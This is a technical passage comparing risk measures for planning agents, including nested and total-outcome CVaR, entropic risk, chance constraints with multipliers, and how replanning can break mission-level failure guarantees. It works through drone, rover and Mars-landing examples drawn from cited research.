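A mission's cost can also exceed the nested CVaR value with probability greater than α. It exceeds total-outcome CVaR with probability at most α, because total-outcome CVaR is never below VaR at the same level. Suppose a mission has 20 steps, each with a 4% chance of ending it at a cost of 100, and α is 5%. Nested CVaR treats each 4% chance as 80%, so its value is just under 100. The mission costs 100, and so exceeds the nested value, with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. At each step, there is a chance of up to α that the outcome is worse than the value at that step, and over T steps these chances can combine to 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ. For 20 steps at 5%, the cost is therefore only guaranteed to stay at or below the nested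 value in at least 36% of missions.

Iancu and colleagues showed that, for two steps with levels α1 and α2, nested CVaR never exceeds total-outcome CVaR at level α if and only if α1 × α2 is at least α. Nested CVaR at 0.2 per step is thus a lower bound on total-outcome CVaR at 0.04. A developer who uses the same level for both measures meets this condition only if the level is 1.

The reverse guarantee, that the nested value is never too low, is much harder to meet. If each step has ten equally likely outcomes, the measure has to use the worst outcome at the second step unless α is above 0.91. For any number of steps, the lowest nested measure that never understates total-outcome CVaR uses the worst outcome in every situation the mission reaches with probability 1 − α or less. At α = 0.0001, this includes almost everything after the first random event. If failure is possible from each of those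 situations, however remotely, the failure-only value is 1, so the measure is safe but can't distinguish a good drone from a bad one.

For CVaR, the gap also has a known limit. When no cost is negative, the nested value is at most α/(α1 × α2 × … × αT) times the total-outcome CVaR. If this ratio is below 1, the nested value cannot exceed the total-outcome CVaR. With every level set to 0.1 and three steps, the ratio is 100, and the sheltered route reaches it.

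Total-outcome CVaR can also exceed the nested value. With two steps of ten equally likely outcomes each, a nested level of 0.2 at each step, and a total-outcome level of 0.04, it can be up to twice as large. For example, if four of the ten first outcomes each lead to a 10% chance of a cost of 1 and the other six lead to no cost, the worst 4% of missions all cost 1. Total-outcome CVaR is therefore 1, while the nested value is 0.5.

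For longer missions, computing this second factor requires an algorithm whose running time grows like N to the power T², where N is the number of outcomes per step, so it is practical only for very few steps. For the wider class of coherent measures that includes CVaR and weights outcomes by their rank, Iancu and colleagues proved that finding the factors is NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect a general table for converting nested values into total-outcome ones.

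### The worst-case-model interpretation

Defenders of nesting have a good argument that its value is meaningful for the mission as a whole. CVaR can also be defined, as in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), as the expected cost under a worst-case change to the probabilities, where the probability of any outcome may rise by a factor of at most 1/α and the total must remain 1. Nested CVaR applies this change separately at every step, so its value is the expected total cost under the worst model in a family of models. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) write in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* that this connection gives the recursive objective "a global interpretation".

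With a failure-only cost, v is the highest failure probability that any model in the family allows. If α is 0.1 and v is at most Δ, the policy meets the target even if the developer has underestimated the probability of every harmful transition by a factor of ten. This claim is stronger than meeting the target under the developer's own model, and auditors have good reason to want it because models of rare events are often wrong.

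The interpretation also explains the choice between the two routes. The sheltered route relies on three probability estimates and the direct route on one. If all of these estimates are ten times too low, the sheltered route fails in 0.001 of missions and the direct route in 0.0005. An agent that accounts for such errors is right to prefer the direct route.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that total-outcome CVaR also has a worst-case interpretation. Its family of models allows errors at each step, but the product of the inflation factors along any one trajectory can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, if the gust is ten times as likely as the model assumes, there is no allowance left for errors about the stabilizer and the brake. Chow and colleagues consider the nested family very conservative because it allows the worst case at every step.

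Whether v deserves attention thus depends on whether the family resembles the errors the developer could have made. Several checks help to decide this.

At α = 0.1, any event with a nominal probability of 10% or more is certain under some model in the family. The drone's family therefore includes a model in which a gust with a nominal probability of 10% arrives at every step. An ordinary flight log would rule out that model.

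A developer who misjudges how often one part fails may well misjudge the others by a similar factor. If each of the three 1% events is actually three times as likely, the sheltered route fails with probability 0.03³, or 0.000027. Total-outcome CVaR gave 0.00001, which is too low, and nested CVaR gave 0.001, which is 37 times too high.

**Common causes.** A gust strong enough to upset the drone may also overload the stabilizer and the brake. If each of those two parts fails half the time in such a gust, the failure probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 2.5 times the nested value. The developer's estimate of 1% was too low by a factor of 50, and the family allows for a factor of only ten. Nested CVaR therefore does not protect against a false assumption of independence, although many people would expect caution at every step to do so.

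**Missing events.** Multiplying zero by ten gives zero. If the model contains no cables, no model in the family does either.

**Step length.** Suppose a drone's energy use differs from the plan at each of 100 steps by independent, normally distributed amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At α = 0.1, the total-outcome CVaR of the excess is about 17.5 and the nested CVaR is about 175. If the developer splits each step in two without changing the physics, the total-outcome CVaR stays the same, but the nested CVaR rises to about 248. "Ten times per step" therefore describes model error only for a stated step length, and a developer who changes the decision rate has to justify α again.

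A developer can answer some of these objections by deriving the levels from data. If the stabilizer failed once in 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 4.7%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.21. If it failed 100 times in 10,000 trials, the limit is about 1.2% and α is about 0.85. Applied to all three events, these limits give worst-case failure probabilities for the sheltered route of about 0.0001 and 0.0000016. The recursion still works if the levels differ between states. But most published designs use one α throughout and choose it to express an attitude to risk, so its reciprocal has no particular connection with the quality of the model.

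### A rover that plans with nested risk

*Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) describes a representative design. A simulated rover crosses a square grid in which obstacles fill a quarter of the cells, and its moves sometimes take it to the wrong cell. Hitting an obstacle incurs a penalty of 10. Each move uses 2 units of fuel, and a separate constraint limits fuel use. Both the objective and the constraint are nested, with a discount factor of 0.95.

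The experiment compared average cost with nested CVaR and nested entropic value at risk (EVaR), a coherent measure that is never lower than CVaR at the same level. Both risk measures used a level of 0.15. The experiment ran each policy 100 times on maps where some obstacles had a 20% chance of shifting to a neighbouring cell, and counted the runs with a collision.

| Grid | Average cost | Nested CVaR | Nested EVaR |
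|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 5.10; 9% collided | at least 7.76; 1% | at least 7.99; 0% |
| 15 × 15 | 7.53; 18% | at least 9.22; 3% | at least 11.04; 0% |
| 20 × 20 | 8.98; 21% | at least 12.76; 5% | at least 15.28; 2% |

The cautious policies collided far less often, which is good evidence that nested objectives can make a planner safer in practice. But on every grid, the policy with the fewest collisions also had the highest risk value, because EVaR gives a higher number than CVaR, and CVaR gives a higher number than the average. An auditor who compared these values across objectives would therefore rank the policies in reverse order of safety.

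The values don't give a useful bound on collisions either. Dividing the CVaR figures by the obstacle cost of 10 gives 78%, 92% and 128%, while the observed collision rates were 1%, 3% and 5%. Even these weak bounds aren't valid. First, with a discount factor of 0.95, a collision at step 20 counts for only 36% of its cost. Second, the optimization gives a lower bound on the best achievable risk value (hence the "at least" in the table), but a safety argument requires an upper bound on the value of the policy the rover will follow.

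Ahmadi and colleagues also use the worst-case-model interpretation to argue that coherent risk objectives can account for modelling errors. A level of 0.15 covers transition probabilities that are up to 6.7 times too low. It doesn't cover an obstacle in a cell the planner believes is free, because that error is in the cost function and reweighting the rover's moves can't correct it. The cautious policies probably worked with shifted obstacles because they kept the rover away from obstacles in general.

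A developer could get a valid bound from this design by fixing the finished policy and running the nested recursion with a cost of 1 at the first collision and no discount. The same recursion with averages in place of CVaR gives the failure probability itself.

### The entropic exception

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which trains language models on people's preferences, uses one symbol for nested CVaR and nested entropic risk, since its method works with either. For an auditor, the two are very different. The entropic risk measure (ERM) of a cost C is

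ERM(C) = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)]

where β > 0 sets the degree of caution. As β approaches 0, ERM approaches the average cost, and as β grows, it approaches the highest possible cost.

Applying ERM at every step gives the same number as applying it once to the total cost C. The inner step produces (1/β) ln of the conditional expectation of exp(βC). The outer step multiplies this by β and takes the exponential, which leaves the conditional expectation. Averaging that over the earlier events gives the overall expectation of exp(βC). *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to compute policies by backward recursion. A developer can therefore nest the objective and still give the auditor a number that depends only on the distribution of the mission's total cost.

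That number limits the probability of a high total cost. The total reaches K exactly when exp(βC) reaches exp(βK). A non-negative quantity can't reach a given level with a probability higher than its average divided by that level, so

Pr(C ≥ K) ≤ E[exp(βC)] / exp(βK) = exp(−β(K − ERM))

If β is 0.5, ERM is 12 and every failed mission costs at least 40, the bound is exp(−14), or about 8 in 10 million, so the policy easily meets a limit of 0.0001. From a nested CVaR of 12 with the same failure cost, we could conclude only that the drone fails in at most 12/40, or 30%, of its missions.

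ERM also ranks the drone's two routes correctly. If failure is the only cost, ERM depends only on the failure probability and rises with it, no matter how many events a failure requires.

The bound is reliable if the developer computes ERM from a model by recursion, but it can be far too low if they estimate ERM from a sample that contains no failures. Suppose a mission has a cost of 40 if it fails, which happens with probability 0.00001, and 10 otherwise. At β = 0.5, the true ERM is about 17.0 and the bound is 0.0000103, very close to the true probability. But 1,000 simulated missions will almost certainly include no failure, so the developer would estimate ERM as 10 and report a bound of 0.0000003, about 33 times lower than the actual failure probability.

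Several design choices can also invalidate the bound or change its meaning. ERM depends on the unit of cost, so a developer who switches from minutes to seconds has to divide β by 60 to keep the same policy. With a discount factor γ, Hau and colleagues show that β must be multiplied by γ at each step, and the bound then applies only to the discounted total cost.

Some applications change the level over time for other reasons. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) mentions pension planning. The nested value then no longer equals the ERM of the total cost, but it is at least as high as the ERM at the lowest level used, so the bound holds with that level. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.25 during the mission and the nested value is still 12, the bound for K = 40 is exp(−7), or about 0.0009, which no longer proves that the mission meets the target.

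Because the bound holds for every β, an auditor can compute the ERM of a finished policy at several values of β and keep the lowest bound. EVaR of the total cost at level Δ does this in one step, since it is the lowest cost threshold for which some β brings the bound down to Δ. In the example with β = 0.5 and ERM = 12, the threshold for Δ = 0.0001 is 12 + ln(10,000)/0.5, or about 30.4, and trying other values of β could only lower it. The policy passes because a failed mission costs at least 40.

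This holds for EVaR of the total cost, but not for the nested EVaR that Ahmadi and colleagues' rover minimizes. In the 20-step mission with a 4% chance of loss at each step, nested EVaR at 5%, like nested CVaR, is below 100, but the total cost is still 100 in 56% of cases.

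## Building the target into the agent's objective

A developer can give the agent an objective that covers the whole mission instead of trying to extract a failure probability from a nested value. The most direct choice is a mission-wide chance constraint, under which the agent minimizes time, fuel or another cost while keeping Pr(failure) at or below Δ. Total-outcome CVaR and entropic measures limit the probability of a high total cost, which also limits the probability of failure if every failed mission has at least a known total cost. Agents that run indefinitely have no total cost, so they need a different objective.

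### Putting a price on failure

Ono and colleagues compute a policy that meets a mission-wide limit in four steps.

1. Replace the probability with a sum. Let It be 1 if the system is in a failure state at step t, and 0 otherwise. By Boole's inequality, the same sum rule that lets a developer divide a limit among several failure events, Pr(failure at any step) ≤ E[I1 + I2 + … + IT]. Keeping the right-hand side at or below Δ therefore meets the target.
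2. Add the sum to the mission's total cost C with a multiplier λ, and minimize E[C + λ(I1 + I2 + … + IT)]. The multiplier is the price of a failure in the units of C, such as minutes or metres.
3. For a fixed λ, solve this problem by ordinary backward recursion, which works because each step contributes its own term. A second recursion on the resulting policy gives r(λ), the value of its sum from step 1.
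4. Search for the right λ. Raising λ never raises r(λ), so the algorithm can keep one value that is too low and one that is high enough, and bring them together with a standard root-finding routine. It returns the policy for the higher value, which meets the limit.

Before the search, the algorithm tests both extremes. If r(0) is at or below Δ, the agent meets the limit without any penalty. If the policy that minimizes only the sum still exceeds Δ, the problem has no solution in this form, and the developer has to change the drone or the mission.

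Developers often choose a failure penalty by hand and train the agent once. This is step 3 without the search, and no one can tell whether the penalty is large enough to meet Δ until someone computes r(λ).

Another shortcut is to limit the failure probability at each step. Wang and Gros warn that this controls the mission's risk only very indirectly. With 500 steps and an independent failure probability of 0.0001 at each, the drone fails in 4.9% of missions. Dividing the mission's limit equally among the 500 steps would be safe, but it would also forbid a single manoeuvre with a risk of 0.00005, even if every other step were harmless. The sum in step 1 lets the agent take risks where they save the most.

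As with training costs, ending the simulated mission at its first failure keeps the sum from counting one failed mission several times. But a crashed drone also stops accumulating flight time, so crashing can reduce the total penalty. To prevent this, the developer should penalize a failed mission at least as much as the longest successful one.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 100 × 100 cells with obstacles in 50 steps. They ran each finished policy 10,000 times:

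| Limit Δ | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure rate | 0.06% | 0.81% | 8.05% |
| Computed r(λ) | 0.09% | 0.95% | 8.70% |

The policies met every limit without being much safer than necessary. For the 0.1% limit, the computed value is stronger evidence than the simulation, because a policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% would produce six or fewer failures in 10,000 runs about 13% of the time.

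### When no multiplier reaches the limit

The same researchers planned a landing on real Martian terrain, with four million possible positions at each of three control stages. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counted as failure, and the plan minimized the expected distance the rover would have to drive after landing to visit its science targets. With the probability of failure limited to 1%, the best aiming point was near a target labelled D, with an expected drive of 637.81 metres and a computed failure probability of 0.990%.

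With a limit of 0.1%, the aiming point jumped to target E, where there are fewer obstacles. The expected drive rose to 644.82 metres and the failure probability fell to 0.016%, about a sixth of the limit. As λ rises past about 800, the best aiming point switches from D to E and r(λ) drops from above the limit to far below it, so no λ gives exactly 0.1%.

For example, suppose a drone can take three routes, which last 20, 27 and 28 minutes and have failure probabilities of 0.0004, 0.00009 and 0.00001. The 27-minute route is the fastest that meets a limit of 0.0001. But the 20-minute route has the lowest sum of time and penalty for any λ below about 20,500 minutes, and the 28-minute route has the lowest sum for any higher λ. The method therefore returns the 28-minute route.

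The extra cost has a simple upper bound. The returned policy minimizes cost plus λ times risk, and any competitor that meets the limit has a risk of at most Δ, so the competitor can be cheaper by at most

λ × (Δ − r(λ))

For the drone, this product is 1.85 minutes, and the actual loss is one minute. For the Mars landing, it is 801 × 0.00084, or 0.67 metres of driving. A developer who sees a large gap between Δ and r(λ) should compute this product before looking for a better algorithm, because the gap may cause almost no loss.

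Choosing between routes at random can use the part of the risk limit that a single route leaves unused. If the drone takes the 20-minute route on 23% of missions and the 28-minute route on the others, its average failure probability is 0.0001 and its average flight takes 26.2 minutes, which is shorter than any single route that meets the limit. However, 23% of its missions carry four times the permitted risk. A regulator who applies the limit to each mission would reject this, while one who applies it to the average might accept it. Whether the limit applies to each mission or to the average also matters when missions start in different conditions. Using a single λ for all of them limits the average risk, while running a separate search for each starting state limits the risk of every mission.

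The computation is practical for problems small enough to store in a table. Across 40 versions of the Mars problem, the search needed 16 rounds of recursion on average and took about three minutes on an ordinary processor of the time. The guarantee uses the regulator's units, but it holds only for the model, so if the model's wind distribution is wrong, r(λ) is wrong too.

### The exact method

Wang and Gros's exact solution finds the lowest-cost policy that meets the limit without a multiplier. It adds an entire function to the state, which gives, for each position, the probability that the mission has stayed safe so far and the agent is now there. Each action updates this function. At the end of the mission, the function's values sum to the probability that the whole mission was safe, and the algorithm assigns an infinite cost if that sum is below 1 − Δ.

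The function supplies the missing information about risk in other branches of the mission, but even with only ten positions and probabilities rounded to whole percentages, there are about 47 trillion possible functions. Wang and Gros demonstrate the method on a two-step problem with one position variable and present it as a basis for approximations. Most developers will do better to accept the small, known loss of the multiplier method.

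### Limiting total-outcome CVaR

A developer may prefer total-outcome CVaR because the size of a loss matters as well as its frequency. CVaR also implies a probability limit:

If CVaR of C at level α is below K, then Pr(C ≥ K) < α

If the average cost of the worst fraction α of cases is below K, the probability that the cost reaches K must be less than α. Otherwise, every case in that fraction would cost at least K, and so would their average. If every failed mission costs at least K, a developer who sets α to Δ and keeps this average below K also keeps the probability of failure below Δ.

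An agent can meet the safety target even when its CVaR is above K. If a drone fails in 0.00005 of its missions and each failure costs 50,000, its CVaR at α = 0.0001 is at least 25,000. With K at 10,000, the CVaR test is inconclusive even though the drone fails half as often as the limit allows. Capping the cost at K fixes this. The capped CVaR is below K exactly when Pr(C ≥ K) is below α, because the average over the worst fraction α of missions can reach K only if every mission in that fraction costs at least K. But an agent trained on the capped cost would have no reason to prefer a minor collision to a disastrous one, so the cap belongs in the audit and not necessarily in the training objective.

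Minimizing CVaR requires another way of writing it:

CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α

For the mission in the first section that cost 0, 10 or 100, the best z at α = 5% is 10, and the formula gives 10 + (0.02 × 90)/0.05 = 46, as before. Once z is fixed, the objective is an ordinary expectation. The algorithm adds the remaining allowance, z minus the cost so far, to the state. It runs the backward recursion with a single penalty at the end of the mission for any cost above z, repeats this for other values of z and keeps the best. If the drone's model has 10,000 states and the allowance has 1,000 possible values, the recursion must cover ten million combinations.

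An example in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) shows why the agent needs this information. The agent incurs a random first cost, then chooses up to twice between a gamble with a better average and a sure result that ends the mission. Rewards count as negative costs, so lower is better. Always gambling gives an average total of −5.0 and a CVaR of −1.96 at α = 0.1, while the best policy for CVaR lowers the CVaR to −2.50. That policy takes the sure result at the first choice if the cost so far is at least 0.2, and at the second if it is at least −1.1. An agent that sees only which choice it faces can't follow this policy.

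The risk measure for which the policy is optimal also changes during the mission. Moghimi and Ku derive this change in *Beyond CVaR* for spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. In their example, an agent starts with 60% of the weight on CVaR at α = 0.25 and 40% on CVaR at α = 0.8. Partway through, the same policy is optimal for a measure with 59% of the weight on CVaR at α = 0.3 and 41% on the plain average. An auditor who tests the agent mid-mission against the original measure would be using the wrong criterion.

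### An error in the compact version

The cost so far can take a wide range of values, so Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Their recursion uses the worst-case interpretation of CVaR. If the worst case makes a next state ξ times as likely, an agent at risk level α continues from that state at level αξ. The approach was also supposed to give one policy that is optimal for every starting level, and many later algorithms built on it.

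In 2023 Jia Lin Hau and others published a counterexample in which the method returns an inferior policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the error to how the recursion evaluates policies.

For example, suppose a drone meets strong wind on half its missions. A calm mission costs 6. In wind, the drone can land, which always costs 60, or continue, which costs 100 or 0 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, landing has a CVaR of 60, because the windy missions are the worst half. Continuing has a CVaR of 53, because the worst half then consists of the quarter of missions that cost 100 and another quarter that cost 6. The recursion returns 51, which no policy achieves.

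The recursion chooses the best action in wind separately for each risk level. The drone lands if the level is below 5/6 and continues if it is above. The worst case for landing is certain wind, which corresponds to level 1, but at that level the recursion assumes that the drone continues, at an average cost of 50. The worst case for continuing leaves the chance of wind at one half, which corresponds to level 0.5, but there the recursion assumes that the drone lands. It therefore never evaluates either action in its own worst case. The recursion ultimately selects level 5/6, where the two actions tie. If it picks landing, the developer gets a policy with a CVaR of 60 but a reported CVaR of 51.

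Godbout and Durand prove that errors of this kind always make the policy look safer than it is. An auditor who relies on the reported value could therefore approve a policy whose true CVaR is above K. The error disappears for policies that ignore the risk level, and it doesn't affect the worst-case interpretation of a fixed policy's CVaR. The safe course is to hold the finished policy fixed and recompute CVaR from the distribution of its total cost.

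They also show that in some problems, no single policy of this form is optimal for every starting level. In the 2023 counterexample, agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 can all reach the same state with a level of 0.5, yet each needs a different action. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest, which suits a developer with a single Δ.

### Learning from rare bad missions

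Total-outcome CVaR is hard to learn from experience in practice, because the standard method gives the agent a signal only when the total cost exceeds z. Kim and Min estimate that roughly a fraction 1 − α of missions give no signal. At α = 0.0001, the agent would learn nothing from about 9,999 of every 10,000 simulated missions. Learning can also stall at an overly cautious policy, because the agent gets no signal for improving missions that already succeed.

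Kim and Min's remedy is to learn two quantities. The first is the probability that the mission will end among the bad cases, given the current state and allowance. The second is the sum of each step's cost weighted by that probability, which gives the agent information at every step. Their algorithm also varies the starting allowance at random, so the agent practises both bold and cautious behaviour.

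On the gambling example, the algorithm reached a CVaR of −2.45, close to the optimum of −2.50. In a second test, an agent crossed a small grid where 30% of its moves went in the wrong direction. The cost function assigned about 50 to hitting an obstacle, 1 to each ordinary step, and about −50 to reaching the goal. The algorithm's policy had a CVaR of 55.84 at α = 0.1, compared with 58.37 for an agent that minimized average cost and 53.34 for the best possible policy. All three values are above 50, so none of them proves that the agent hits an obstacle in fewer than 10% of its missions.

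These results are encouraging for α = 0.1, but a limit of 0.0001 is a thousand times lower. On the grid, the agent also had to start from a policy trained on average cost, and otherwise settled on poor routes. The theory assumes that no single value of the remaining cost has a positive probability. A cost that is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise violates this assumption, so a developer using the method for a pure failure target would have to add some continuous variation to the cost.

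### Entropic objectives

Entropic measures don't need the extra state variable. For any β, a developer can find the policy with the lowest ERM by backward recursion. The tail bound from the previous section then converts that ERM into a limit on Pr(C ≥ K), but choosing β is difficult.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, avoid choosing a single β by computing the optimal policies for all values of β. In a finite model, the same policy stays optimal over intervals of β, so there are only finitely many optimal policies to find. Their algorithm estimates how far β can move before any action changes, then moves β by that amount. The developer then computes the actual probability of a high cost under each policy and keeps the policy with the lowest probability.

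They tested this on a shop that orders stock for ten periods with random demand, which produced a list of 20 policies. Failure meant that total profit was no more than a given share of the best achievable average:

| Policy | Failure at 25% of best average | Failure at 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the entropic list | 0.000013 | 0.000084 |
| Lowest entropic bound | 0.000023 | 0.00012 |
| Highest average profit | 0.00011 | 0.00042 |
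| Nested threshold probability | 0.0015 | 0.0084 |
| Optimum that tracks profit so far | 0.0000006 | 0.0000082 |

With a limit of 0.0001 and the 33% threshold, the best policy on the list passes, but the one with the lowest bound does not, so checking each policy's actual probability is worth the small extra effort. The nested objective, which applies the failure probability again at every period, did worse than ignoring risk. Nested CVaR also did worse than ignoring risk on its own criterion. In the worst 5% of runs, its policy earned an average of 30.00, compared with 31.45 for the policy with the highest average profit and 32.54 for the best on the entropic list.

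The last row shows how much the entropic policies lose by ignoring profit so far. They fail about 20 times as often as the optimum at the 25% threshold and ten times as often at the 33% threshold. Marthe and colleagues expect a much smaller gap in problems where the agent only has to reach a goal, because the cost so far varies less among missions in the same state. The bridge drone's task is closer to that kind of problem.

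The shop operates for a fixed number of periods, but many missions have no fixed length. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, cover these without discounting. For a fixed β, let w(s) be the lowest achievable average of exp(β × remaining cost) from state s. It satisfies

w(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(βc(s, a, s′)) · w(s′)

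with w = 1 once the mission has ended. Taking the logarithm of w and dividing by β gives ERM. Since EVaR at level α is the lowest value of ERM + ln(1/α)/β over all β, the algorithm solves the recursion for a grid of β values and keeps the best policy. As before, the policy passes if its EVaR at Δ is below K. The resulting policy always takes the same action in the same state, without reference to elapsed time or cost so far, which makes it easy to inspect.

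Every policy must eventually end the mission. A model that lets a drone hover forever violates this condition, and including the drone's battery charge in the state fixes this. Even when every policy ends the mission, ERM can be infinite. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, each step costs 0.2 and the mission continues with probability 0.9. The average total cost is 2, but ERM is about 6.1 at β = 0.5 and infinite once β exceeds 0.527.

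The same example shows why a discount factor is a poor substitute for random mission length. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no random ending, the total is always exactly 2, so ERM is 2 for every β. But when the mission ends at random, the total reaches 10 in about 0.6% of cases. Nested CVaR instead overstates the risk. At any α of 0.9 or less, it is computed as if the mission continued at every step, so its value is infinite.

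### Capital requirements

Like the imaginary Robot Certification Agency, which asked for a deposit before each mission, financial regulators require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its claims. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) turns this requirement into an objective for agents. A regulator or the developer first defines an acceptance set, the set of acceptable streams of gains and losses. The objective is the lowest premium, such as the initial capital, that makes the agent's stream acceptable when the operator can add or withdraw money along the way.

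The framework is appealing because the regulator can state the requirement directly instead of choosing a risk measure for every step. Its special cases include nested measures, total-outcome CVaR and expected utility, which differ in their acceptance sets and in what the agent must remember. An insurer may need to remember its accumulated wealth, and an agent that minimizes CVaR may need to remember the current risk level.

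The relevance of the guarantee in Haskell and colleagues' framework depends on the acceptance set. Suppose the set requires that the operator can pay for all damage, and a collision costs at most 20,000. A deposit of 20,000 then satisfies the requirement for one mission even if the drone is certain to crash. The framework therefore suits rules about compensation. To use it for a failure target, a developer would have to include the limit on failure probability in the acceptance set, which brings back the chance constraint and its computational difficulties.

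### Agents that run without end

Some agents, such as the controller of a power grid, have no natural end to their mission. If failures occur at any constant rate above zero, the probability of at least one failure approaches 1 over time. A limit on that probability over the agent's whole life is therefore useless, so regulators limit the failure rate per hour instead.

Rojas and Lee propose long-run measures, which they call ergodic, for agents of this kind. The objective averages the risk of individual steps over time:

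the limit, as n grows, of (ρ(C1) + ρ(C2) + … + ρ(Cn)) / n

Here ρ might be CVaR of the cost at one step. In two simple experiments, agents with this objective moved to the state with the better CVaR after their risk level or the costs changed. Rojas and Lee also argue that nested measures are incompatible with continual learning, because time consistency stops new observations from changing how risky one outcome is relative to another. This argument relies on the overly strict reading of time consistency described earlier, so it is a weak reason to reject nesting.

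A long-run CVaR of energy use, delay and damage doesn't measure how often the agent fails. The developer can make the objective the number of failures per step by scoring each step 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and using the plain average as ρ. For an agent that makes ten decisions a second, a target of 0.0002 failures per hour becomes 0.0002/36,000, or about 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, failures per step. The developer can enforce this limit with a multiplier, as in the mission-wide method.

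What happens after a failure matters more in a mission with no end than in one that ends. If the agent stops operating for good after a failure, it fails at most once, so its failure rate over unlimited hours is zero and every policy meets the target. The model therefore has to include repair or replacement. The rate should count only operating hours, because otherwise a slow repair would improve the agent's score.

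Rojas and Lee require that an agent can compute its long-run risk accurately from a finite stretch of recent observations. When failures are rare, that stretch must be very long. At 0.0002 failures per hour, an agent that looks back over 1,000 hours will usually find no failures, so it can't tell from its own record whether it meets the target.

### The objectives compared

In the table, K is a cost that every failed mission reaches. All the guarantees assume that the developer's model is correct.

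| Objective | What it guarantees | Extra state | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint with a multiplier (Ono and colleagues) | Pr(failure) ≤ Δ | None | No λ reaches the limit, so the policy costs more than necessary |
| Exact chance constraint (Wang and Gros) | Pr(failure) ≤ Δ at the lowest cost | A function over all positions | Too large to compute |
| Total-outcome CVaR, tracking cost | Pr(failure) < α if CVaR is below K | Cost so far | Too few bad missions to learn from |
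| Total-outcome CVaR, tracking risk level | The same, but only after recomputing CVaR | Current risk level | Reported CVaR is too low |
| EVaR of the undiscounted total | Pr(failure) ≤ α if EVaR is below K | None | Loose bound, or an infinite value |
| Capital requirement | Gains and losses stay within the acceptance set | Depends on the set | The operator can pay for failures instead of preventing them |
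| Long-run average of failures | A limit on failures per hour | None | A failure that ends operation counts as a rate of zero |

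## Keeping a mission guarantee valid while the mission is under way

A mission guarantee holds only for the policy it was computed for. A failure probability of 0.0001, for example, is an average over everything that can happen when the agent follows that policy from take-off to landing. If the agent switches to another rule for choosing actions halfway through, the figure no longer applies.

Many robots could meet too many situations to plan for in advance, so they plan a short way ahead, act, observe the result and plan again. Each new plan needs a risk level or a limit, and reusing the original one can invalidate the mission guarantee. An agent that can store its whole policy and look up each action avoids this problem.

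### An agent that abandons its plan

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives an example of how this happens with total-outcome CVaR at α = 0.1. The agent's first move gains 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. In B, the agent can choose either 0 or a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

Gains count as negative costs here. The worst 10% of missions are the ones that reach B. If the agent gambles there, 1% of all missions cost 2 and 9% cost −1, so CVaR is (0.01 × 2 − 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = −0.7. If it declines the gamble, CVaR is 0. (The original example uses returns, so its values are 0.7 and 0.) Gambling in B is therefore the better plan when judged from the start.

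Once the agent is in B, however, CVaR at 0.1 covers only the worst tenth of outcomes from there, which gives the gamble a cost of 2. Declining has a cost of 0, so an agent that applies the same level again abandons its plan and declines. The developer has then reported a CVaR of −0.7 for an agent whose real CVaR is 0.

In this case the agent becomes too cautious, and it never incurs the cost of 2. After good luck, the same habit makes an agent less cautious than it planned to be. Gagne and Dayan consider a chain of steps with a 5% chance of disaster at each, and an agent that starts at α = 0.3. The worst 30% of missions include the 5% that end at the first step. The remaining 25% are among the 95% that survive it, so a surviving agent has to continue at 25/95, or about 0.26, and then at about 0.22 after another step. If it stays at 0.3, it takes more risk than the plan allowed. In their simulation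 of walking past a lava pit, the precommitted agent took a riskier route at first and kept further from the pit later on. An agent that used the same α throughout did not become more cautious towards the end.

### Fresh limits add up

Probability limits have the same problem. Suppose a mission has ten successive phases and a limit of 1%, and the agent plans each phase separately with that same limit. It can then fail in 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of its missions. The risk of the first phase counts against the 1% even when that phase ends safely, because the limit applies to all missions, including those that failed in the first phase.

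*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a car on a racetrack with two sharp curves, where the car's overall chance of crashing must not exceed 10%. Taking the first curve at 100 mph carries a 10% chance of a crash, as does taking the second at 90 mph, and 70 mph is safe on both. The car first plans to take the first curve fast and the second slowly, which meets the limit. If it gets through the first curve and plans again with a new 10% limit, it takes the second curve fast as well. Replanning this way raises its overall chance of crashing to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

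A mission can exceed its risk limit even if each plan's limit is scaled down to the plan's length. Suppose a mission has T steps and a risk limit of Δ, the agent plans N steps ahead, and each plan may use a risk of ΔN/T. A plan can put all of that risk on its first step, which is the only step the agent carries out before it plans again. If every plan does this, the total risk over T steps can reach ΔN. A drone with a limit of 0.0001 that plans 25 steps ahead could therefore have a 0.0025 probability of failing its mission.

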